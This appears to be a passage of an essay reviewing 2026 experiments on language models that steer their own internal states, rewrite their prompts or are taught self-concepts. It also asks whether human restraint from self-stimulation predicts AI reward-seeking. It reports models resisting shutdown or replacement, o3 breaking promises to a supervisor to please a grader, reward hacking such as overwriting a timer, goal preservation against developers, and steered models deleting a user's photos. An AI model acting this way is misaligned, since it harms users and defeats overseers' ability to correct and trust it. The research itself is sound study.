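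They then cleared the adjustment and offered the model three commands. One applied the adjustment again at a strength the model could choose, and they told the model in the prompt that it could learn the effect only by trying it. Another cleared any adjustment from the next reply, and the third only recorded a short note. Over eight more rounds, they asked the model how things were going. From the second of these rounds, they steered every reply unless the model had used a command to change that.

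| Imposed adjustment | Share of steered turns on which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Unpleasant, full dose | About 35% |
| Unpleasant, half dose | About 21% |
| Random directions | About 7% |
| Pleasant | 4–5% |

The model rarely gave itself the pleasant adjustment. After exposure to a full pleasant dose, it used the command at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations. When its earlier replies had not been steered, it did so in 10 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In those unsteered conversations, it had no experience of the adjustment and was trying an unexplained command. In one published conversation, it took half a dose of the pleasant vector, reported "a slight sharpening of my analytical capabilities", and cleared the adjustment in the same reply.

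The tool's labels can't explain why OLMo cleared the unpleasant adjustment more often than the others, because it saw the same commands and descriptions each time. The word "reset" may still matter, though, because a vector made from passages about frustration could make a model more likely to write that something needs resetting, as people often do when a machine malfunctions. OLMo could also have reacted to gloomy text in its earlier replies. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this test doesn't separate the effect of the hidden state from that of the text, and they ran it on only one model. Even at full strength, OLMo left the unpleasant adjustment in place on about two-thirds of turns.

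Another of their experiments does separate the two. A model wrote about "visits" to two zones with meaningless names, without any steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the text through the model again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same at every dose, but the model's stored record of processing it differed. In five of seven models, a more pleasant dose reliably moved the choice towards the steered zone.

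The hidden state can affect a choice without leaving any sign in the text. It is less clear that the model treated the state as its own. In the three models tested, applying the steering to passages about a visit by someone called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as applying it to passages about the model's own visits. Steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The steering seems to have made the model treat a zone as good or bad for anyone.

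Training also matters. The effect was very small in the version of OLMo that had only learned to predict text, and it appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage of training that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The valence vector hardly changed between stages, so this training apparently connected an existing pattern to the model's choices. Berg and Kaiser reply that animals also learn through reward which states to seek or escape, and nobody concludes from this that animals have no stake in those states. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the behaviour just because training produced it, but it doesn't show that the model has a stake in its own states.

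### Forty vectors with names

In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (June 2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave two models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B, a much wider choice of 40 vectors. These included moods such as calm and melancholic, traits such as focused, real drugs from caffeine to fentanyl, drugs from novels, and oddities such as goblins. The researchers built each vector by comparing about 150 stories told by a narrator in the relevant state with stories told by a neutral narrator. They ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon and warn that the work is rough. Sauers and colleagues had earlier let another model, Kimi K2, steer itself in a similar way.

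When the models could explore the vectors freely, both picked the creative, focused and curious vectors roughly twice as often as any other. Unlike OLMo, they could see each vector's name. The first time a model picks a vector, it can judge only by the name and description, and these three names describe qualities that developers train assistants to show. The preference is therefore weak evidence that the models favoured the states themselves.

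A placebo version, in which the tool did nothing, helps to separate the effect of a vector's name from the effect of the steering. Negative vectors such as melancholic and dissociated made up about three times as large a share of the smaller model's picks with real steering as with the placebo. The larger model showed no clear difference. UK AISI suggests that the smaller model may have preferred these states or been testing whether vectors cancel out. Steering towards gloom may also have made gloomy words more likely, including the names of other gloomy vectors.

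In early runs the models often took doses so high that they could no longer write the command to clear them. They got stuck repeating themselves, sometimes in distressing language. The woman with the dial, by contrast, could still ask her family to take her stimulator away. These breakdowns don't show that the models were seeking more and more of the state, because a single large dose could also cause one. The researchers added a monitor that cleared the vectors the first time a model's text broke down and ended the session the second time.

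In about 1,000 runs on school maths problems, neither model used a vector unless the instructions required it. When using one was required, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while the larger model's barely changed.

The smaller model, at least, behaved differently when the work was frustrating. A simulated user set a maths problem, sometimes an impossible one, and rejected every answer for five rounds, even correct ones. The smaller model used a vector in up to 68 per cent of these runs, and the larger model in less than 10 per cent.

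The details poorly fit UK AISI's description of this as "genuine self-medication behaviour". The smaller model's rate was about 10 per cent with a neutral user and no higher with an aggressive one. It rose to around 70 per cent only when the user was sarcastic. If something like distress were responsible, aggression should presumably have raised the rate too. The rate also counts any run with at least one use, and the first use comes before the model has been steered, so the rate can't depend on how the vector affects the model.

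The smaller model mostly picked "focused" and "creative", which are sensible names to choose after someone rejects your work. Its second most common choice was "dumbed_down", which it had never picked when exploring freely. The researchers suggest it might work as an off switch under pressure. But they had shortened the list of options for these tasks to some productivity vectors and a few others, so the model had far fewer alternatives to "dumbed_down". In at least one run, the model chose "honest" and then told the user slightly more bluntly that the problem was impossible.

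### Models steered towards pain

If OLMo cleared the unpleasant vector because it was unpleasant, we might expect models to be even more likely to clear a vector for pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pain direction in 25 open models by comparing sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with other sentences. They then gave three steered Qwen 2.5 models a choice of two buttons. They had first trained these models not to automatically deny having feelings, because the denials interfered with the task.

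One early result looked like relief-seeking. In one version of the experiment, one button was described as relieving the model's pain but deleting photos of the user's children, and the other did nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model pressed the first button again 24 per cent of the time if the first press had turned the steering off, and 94 per cent of the time if the steering had secretly stayed on. Patients likewise ask for more painkillers when their first dose was a placebo.

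Further tests largely ruled out this interpretation. Steering in a random direction produced nearly as large a gap between the working and fake buttons, so the repeated presses depended on the model being steered at all, not on it being steered towards pain. When relief had no downside, the same model chose it 56 per cent of the time under the pain vector and 86 per cent with no steering. It also chose to delete the photos more often when the button offered no relief (75 per cent) than when it did (55 per cent), and it never chose to delete them without steering.

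The steered model doesn't seem to have had a settled preference for harm either. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the vector disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm. They say an independent replication by Allchin and colleagues, *Steering, not relief-seeking*, reached the same conclusion about relief.

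The order of the options also had a large effect, which makes the choices poor evidence of what the model prefers. At the standard dose, the model chose to delete the photos 95 per cent of the time when that button came first. The average over both orders was about 75 per cent, which implies about 55 per cent when the button came second. At one and a half times the dose, the pattern reversed, and the model chose deletion 40 per cent of the time when the button came first and 71 per cent when it came second.

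Tagliabue and colleagues also tried tools without such loaded descriptions. One unlabelled button lowered the dose a little with each press. The model pressed it on 4.2 of 10 turns under the pain vector, 4.7 under a random one and 5.0 with no steering. The model may not have noticed any relief, because the software returned only "Done" and the earlier conversation still contained traces of the steering.

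Finally, they repeated Berg and Kaiser's reset test with the pain vector. OLMo cleared it on 2 to 5 per cent of steered turns, less often than it cleared random vectors (7 to 9 per cent). Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B never used the reset in about 2,800 steered turns, even when they described their state in terms such as "a crushing, oppressive force". Training to deny feelings may have kept these two models from engaging with the task. But OLMo also denied having experiences in the same reply where it cleared the unpleasant vector, so such training doesn't always prevent a model from using the tool.

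These results don't directly contradict the earlier one, because the two vectors are quite different. Tagliabue and colleagues built theirs by subtracting sentences about fear, anger and bad events, which removed much of what pain shares with other unpleasant states. When they instead compared every state with neutral text, the pain vector had a similarity of 0.77 to the negative emotion vector, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was only 0.21 for the version they used in most of their tests. The part they removed may have led OLMo to reset.

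They suggest another explanation, that the vector corresponds to the passivity of animals that have learned they can't escape a shock and no longer use an exit when one appears. This would explain why the model ignored relief, but the vector could also just be interfering with the model's decisions. At the least, OLMo's behaviour with one unpleasant vector doesn't generalise to every state with an unpleasant name.

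### Can a model tell what state it is in?

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected the pain vector while a model did a neutral task, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Qwen 2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the vector on while the model answered made little difference at about the dose used in the button experiments.

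A simple statistical classifier that read the activations just before the answer could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly, so the information was still inside the model. After a little extra training, two smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task. The vector also affected behaviour without appearing in the model's reports. When Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between deleting the user's photos and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photos in at least 80 per cent of trials under the pain vector and at most 29 per cent under a sadness vector.

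UK AISI had somewhat more success with a multiple-choice quiz. The researchers steered a model while it processed part of a conversation, turned the steering off, and asked which of ten vectors they had used. When they erased the traces of the steering, the larger model scored roughly 10 per cent, as expected from guessing. With the traces intact, it scored about 14 percentage points higher in the best version of the quiz. The smaller model was much better at recognising pleasant vectors than unpleasant ones, so pain may be especially hard to report.

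Models can also report a state they aren't in. In the placebo sessions, the Qwen3 models often acted intoxicated after taking a "drug" that did nothing. A model may describe bliss because it is imitating the many people who have written about it, or deny any feeling because its developers trained it to.

It is still unknown whether a model feels anything in any of these experiments, and Berg and Kaiser doubt that any behavioural test could settle the question. But their results show that an internal state can change a model's behaviour even while it generates text denying that the state exists.

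### Rewriting their own instructions

A system prompt is text that a model receives before a conversation begins, telling it how to behave. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six commercial models from 2024 and 2025 write their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or signaled that it had finished. It could repeat this up to 20 times.

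Each model received one of three instructions. "Freedom" set no goal and allowed the model to stop immediately. "Happiness" told it to create a happier version of itself, and specified that this meant the model, not the user. "Improvement" told it to create a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant. There were three runs of each combination, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Freedom: runs it ended itself | Happiness | Improvement | What it wrote for happiness |
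|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Short statements of values |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Values, in one case in eight words |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Brief descriptions of contentment and play |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Up to 2,800 words of permission to feel glad |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A series of characters, each rejecting the last |
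| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Prose like a human guide to wellness |

Sonnet's shortest prompt was "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini took on the role of a Weaver, then of a Gardener who complained that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and later of a Weaver again. Under one of its final prompts, GPT-5.1 was "allowed to stop there without second-guessing", but it continued to the limit in all three happiness runs.

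No model tried to become happier when it was free to do anything, so the instruction seems to have produced the happiness prompts. Whether a model stopped depended more on which model it was than on the instruction, which suggests an effect of its training or of hidden instructions from its provider. Opus rejected 72 per cent of its own drafts and GPT-4o rejected 4 per cent. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue past the limit, and the model was still making changes at version 101.

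Many of these changes had little effect. For the improvement runs, Stroganov had five of the models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement, then judge the two answers without knowing which was which. GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell them apart in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version eight times and the new one three times. Opus preferred its new version in seven of ten comparisons, but most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt rather than later revisions.

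The models' values changed little as well. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version, and no model adopted deception or power as a value. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment. Each model's self-written prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. The models seem mostly to have written down values they already had from training.

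These experiments therefore changed instructions and provide little evidence that any goal changed. They also can't show whether a prompt about gladness puts a model in a better state. A researcher could check by measuring the model's activations along Berg and Kaiser's valence vector with and without the prompt. But a prompt full of happy words might raise that measure for the same reason a happy story would.

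### Training a model to say what it is

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what models say they are, then asked the models whether they would accept various modifications. They trained five open models on 1,200 questions and answers for each of five self-descriptions. Depending on the description, they taught a model that it is its parameters (the numbers fixed by training), a single running process, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences. The answers explained when this self would continue or end, but expressed no wishes and never called an ending bad.

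Hao and Ho then presented each model with proposals from an operator and let the model decide. One proposal would replace its "standing objective" with a different one that met the team's requirements equally well. Another would shut the model down and give its work to a second system, which was either identical to the model or unrelated to it.

| What the model learned that it is | Change in how often it refused to end that thing (percentage points) | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
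|---|---|---|---|
| No added description | — | 47% | 58% |
| Its parameters | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| One running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |

In 14 of 20 cases, the training made models more willing to give up things they had not learned to identify with, so it didn't make them more resistant to change in general. Models that identified with their goal almost always accepted an identical replacement, which would keep pursuing that goal. Omohundro's argument predicts the same choice, since an agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to insist on being the one that pursues it.

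But his argument also predicts that an agent will resist losing its goal whatever it believes itself to be. In these models, resistance depended partly on how they had been trained to describe themselves. Refusals to replace the goal rose by only 8 points among models that identified with it. That figure is unreliable because one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision on this proposal in only 9 of 64 attempts before the training, which makes its starting rate very uncertain.

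The wording could also explain the result. A model that has learned "You end when no system pursues that objective" may refuse the proposal because characters in human writing usually resist their own end. Such a refusal would still matter if the model behaved the same way in practice, but Hao and Ho tested only hypothetical choices. The models had no tools, and their goals stayed the same whichever option they picked.

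Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a successor when no backup of themselves would remain. Models that identified with their goal passed it on in 98 per cent of answers. The untrained models passed on their preferences just as often, so the added self-description can't be the reason for the trained models' choice. A cautious engineer replacing a working system would probably also keep its current settings.

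## Whether the human pattern carries over to AI agents

People have had far more chances to change their own desires than AI agents have, so it is tempting to use the human record as a forecast. A hopeful version of the inference runs as follows:

1. People who can reach their own reward directly mostly don't maximise it.
2. This is because reward shaped their desires without becoming what they desire.
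3. Developers train some AI agents in a similar way, by rewarding behaviour so that it becomes more common.
4. Therefore those agents may also decline to maximise their reward, even when they could.

The inference depends heavily on the explanation in the second line. If people leave their reward alone only because brain surgery is expensive and frightening, we can't infer anything from that about a program that could change its reward with a single command.

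### Do people leave their own reward alone?

Many people who can trigger their own reward directly don't keep doing it when access is slow or takes effort. Most patients with Parkinson's disease don't make a habit of taking extra dopamine tablets, and several meditators who could enter jhana at will soon lost interest. *Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012), a student paper named after this kind of direct reward, quotes Robert Heath as saying that people don't stimulate themselves constantly "as long as they're feeling good". Taylor infers that healthy people would not become compulsive, but Heath's patients were severely ill, so he had few contented people to observe. Taylor also expects that a safe, legal and cheap electrode would be popular, given the demand for recreational drugs.

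Another problem is that "reward" in machine learning means the number a training algorithm uses to adjust the agent, which need not involve enjoyment. The closest human equivalent is whatever makes people repeat what they just did, which may not be pleasure. If jhana is a pleasure that hardly makes people want more, as Scott Alexander suggested, then meditators who drift away from it aren't turning down reward in this sense. The woman who kept turning her dial for years is a closer parallel to an agent with a reward button.

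### What reward does to a learner

The AI researcher Alex Turner gave the best-known version of the explanation in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". In the algorithms he discusses, an agent acts and receives a reward *R*. Training then shifts the agent's parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to *R*. Reward is only a multiplier in this calculation, so the agent can learn from it without having any concept of it.

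Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens that processing and the robot gets good at putting rubbish in bins. Later it learns about the button. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up, which is a bad plan by its current goal. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. They have learned to care about things such as dogs and don't want to become someone who cares only about a drug.

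A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

Turner's account holds only if the robot doesn't press the button by accident before its other goals have formed. If the chance of an accidental press were one in a million in each training session, the chance of at least one press over a million sessions would be 63 per cent. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

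A reader commenting on Turner's follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), offers a different explanation of human restraint, which is that people do pursue reward, and many avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way to get it. Both explanations predict that people will avoid heroin, so telling them apart requires a case in which getting reward directly does no harm. Rowland's survey provides a hypothetical one, in which life in the machine and real life were equally happy. Nearly everyone recommended real life, whereas someone who cared only about reward would have had no preference.

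But people do seem to desire reward to some extent. A small majority of Weijers's students recommended a much more pleasant machine to Boris. Turner himself guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. So the second line of the argument is plausible only as the claim that reward has not become the *main* thing people desire.

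### Agents that already know about reward

A child values her friends years before she hears about the brain's reward system, but a language model reads about reward, and about AIs that cheat to get it, before its developers start rewarding its answers. Turner admits in the follow-up that he overlooked this in 2022. If a model sometimes reasons about what will score well, and this raises its score, training will strengthen that reasoning. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly because a model might also act out the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward.

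Some critics never accepted Turner's general claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner's essay was mainly about algorithms that strengthen whatever led to reward, and an agent that plans by predicting its future reward works quite differently. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that a goal such as "score highly" is useful in every training task, so training may strengthen it more often than goals that are useful in only one kind of task.

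Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. He distinguishes this from finding an unintended solution, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. He notes that in an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that gradually encouraged a model to cheat, the model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But the distinction between the two behaviors can be unclear. One of his readers mentions an AI that was supposed to make a program faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero.

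The best evidence on the other side comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents in which they disagree. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

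Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, neither of which had received safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
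| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief in an honest grader. The gap also grew in a test where the model could falsify reports. On trivial matters of coding style, the grader's influence rose across four versions of o3, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and European law, changed much less. The rise was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others, and it comes from a single training run. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and that steering the model against its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward.

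These results are evidence against the idea that reward shapes a model's goals without becoming a goal itself. By the end of training, o3 behaved like a student who writes whatever the examiner likes. That doesn't necessarily mean it would tamper with its own scores, and the study didn't give it the chance to. The study's measure also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to avoid being retrained.

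The similarity between people and language models may come more from imitation than from reward. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, points out that imitating human writing has substantially shaped these models. A model might therefore refuse a reward button because the people it learned from would. Byrnes takes no side on whether human-like behaviour would persist as models become more capable.

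### What restrains people but might not restrain an agent

Even if reward shaped people and agents in the same way, people face obstacles that an agent might not. A brain implant is expensive, a surgeon has to agree, and a doctor usually sets the current. Food is a better guide to what happens when reward is easy to get. Another of Turner's readers attributes the spread of obesity to food becoming far more rewarding to eat.

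Penalties can restrain agents too. In a simplified version of Metoyer's grid, using the reset improved the best possible plan by only about 0.012, and a penalty above about 0.011 per use was enough to remove the reset from that plan. But the agent had a worthwhile task to do instead, so if honest work earned almost nothing, the penalty would have to be much larger to make resetting a bad choice. Developers who monitor an agent also have a role somewhat like the doctor's, so good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what the agent would do alone.

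Tolerance limits how much reward people can get. Suppose the first dose of a drug is worth 1, each later dose is worth 0.8 times the one before, and doing something else is worth 0.3. The seventh dose is worth only 0.26, so a person who cared only about reward would stop after six. If every dose kept its full value, she would never stop. In practice, people may respond to tolerance by taking larger doses, but exhaustion, hunger and illness eventually interrupt them. An AI agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and it doesn't shrink with repetition unless a programmer makes it do so.

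Programmers could set a limit, but that may not be enough, since most of Metoyer's agents with a free reset failed despite a cap on what they could earn from it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI the high scores it seeks, which would cost developers very little. This might reduce cheating, but the AI might also try less hard once it has what it wants.

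People also can't copy themselves. Højmark and colleagues made 36 differently trained copies of each version of o3 just for their tests of coding style, and could compare them without changing the original. An agent with the same access to itself could try an edit on a copy first. If the edit was meant to make it more intelligent, for example, it could check whether the copy's values had changed too, and delete the copy if it disliked the result.

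The ability to test an edit on a copy could encourage agents to edit themselves, because mistakes would do little harm. It could also prevent the problem addicts face when they judge a drug with desires the drug has already changed, because the unedited original would make the decision. But the original would judge by its present goals, so it might reject an edit that the copy sincerely preferred, including one that corrected a mistake in those goals. Developers currently control the copies, so the human comparison is closer for today's models than for an agent that ran its own training.

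Finally, a person's desires compete with one another. Someone who enjoys a drug also wants to keep her job, see her children and avoid embarrassment, and any of these may stop her from taking more. A designer could give an agent a single explicit objective. An agent whose only objective was to clear up rubbish would have even more reason than a person to leave the button alone, while one whose only objective was reward would have no reason to hold back. Language models seem to lie somewhere between these cases. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting, such as coding, but not in another.

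### Does human self-restraint predict goal preservation?

A rival, more worrying inference from the same evidence is that people refuse drugs that would change what they care about because they are protecting their goals. A capable AI would then presumably protect its goals too, even from its developers. Turner's robot already reasons this way when it leaves the button alone because pressing it would change its goal. For the same reason, it might resist a trainer who wanted it to stop clearing up rubbish.

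Yet people often welcome changes to their desires. Most would take a pill that improved their general functioning, and the Asterisk writer was pleased to come home less grumpy. Byrnes observes that people generally think it normal and good for their values to change over the years. He explains this with a theory he calls Approval Reward, in which the human brain produces reward when a person imagines that people she admires would approve of her actions or thoughts. The desires she endorses are therefore roughly those that would impress her friends. If they would admire her for changing her mind, she has little reason to resist the change.

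A planning agent without something like Approval Reward would have Omohundro's reason for preserving its goals, because its desires about its own desires would simply follow from what it wants in the world. Byrnes expects agents trained mainly by reward to be like this unless programmers deliberately build in such a reward, which nobody yet knows how to do.

His theory fits the smoker, who may be ashamed of her craving, but it is only a hypothesis about the brain. The studies of enhancement pills suggest a simpler possibility, that people accept changes which seem to express who they already are. Under either explanation, people can be open to persuasion and still refuse heroin, because they don't judge every change by how well it serves their present first-order desires. Human restraint is therefore poor evidence that an AI would resist correction, and human openness is equally poor evidence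 that it would accept correction unless it has similar second-order desires.

Endorsed desires, the ones an agent wants to have, might not make an AI stable. Byrnes notes that when people reflect, these desires can work against their urges and greatly change their behaviour. An AI with the same conflict and better tools for changing itself might change even more.

### Predictions that could fail

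If the comparison with people is useful, it should predict when agents will use a tool that changes their reward or internal state. Easy access should increase use, as it seems to with food. Being in a bad state should also increase use, since patients often take extra levodopa to escape anxiety or low mood. Trying the tool once should affect later use, because an agent that has never used it judges it by goals the tool has not yet changed.

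| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use the tool more when it is cheap | Use stays the same as the price falls | Metoyer's agents used the reset less as its price rose |
| Agents use it more when someone imposes a bad state | They respond to a bad state as they do to a random change | Mixed: Berg and Kaiser's model often cleared an unpleasant state, but Tagliabue and colleagues found no such effect with pain |
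| Agents that keep learning use it more after trying it once | Early use makes no difference to later use | Very little |
| More training on reward makes models follow the grader more | The gap stays flat in other training runs | The gap grew in o3 |

If a model failed to seek relief, that alone would be hard to interpret. Ferrara's model never reported the pain state he had injected, so a model might ignore a relief button because it can't detect its own condition. The prediction about first use also requires an agent whose parameters keep changing. Berg and Kaiser's model used the pleasant adjustment hardly more often after experiencing it, but they didn't train it between turns, so the experience could not have strengthened a habit as a drug does.

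Redwood Research proposes a more direct experiment, which it calls an honest test. Developers would give a model full control of its own parameters and training process inside a sealed computer system, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its present reward should set it to the maximum even if it expected never to be used again. Turner's account predicts that a model with ordinary goals would not.

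The test would be much more informative if the model took the reward than if it declined. A model that declined might have no interest in reward, or might not believe the offer. It might also behave well because it cares more about being chosen for future use. Training models to pass the test would make it less informative, because a reward-seeking model could learn to distrust such offers.

Turner says he would be proved wrong if a model, after ordinary training, chose more reward over completing the task when it could have only one. The model would have to do this in over 70 per cent of trials across varied tasks, and also interfere with the reward signal itself. He makes a second prediction about models that have never read about AI or reward. If such a model also came to seek reward, the stereotype of the reward-chasing machine could not be the cause. If only models that had read about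 reward came to seek it, the order in which models learn would matter a great deal, and children, who learn to value their friends before they learn about reward, would be a poor guide to them.
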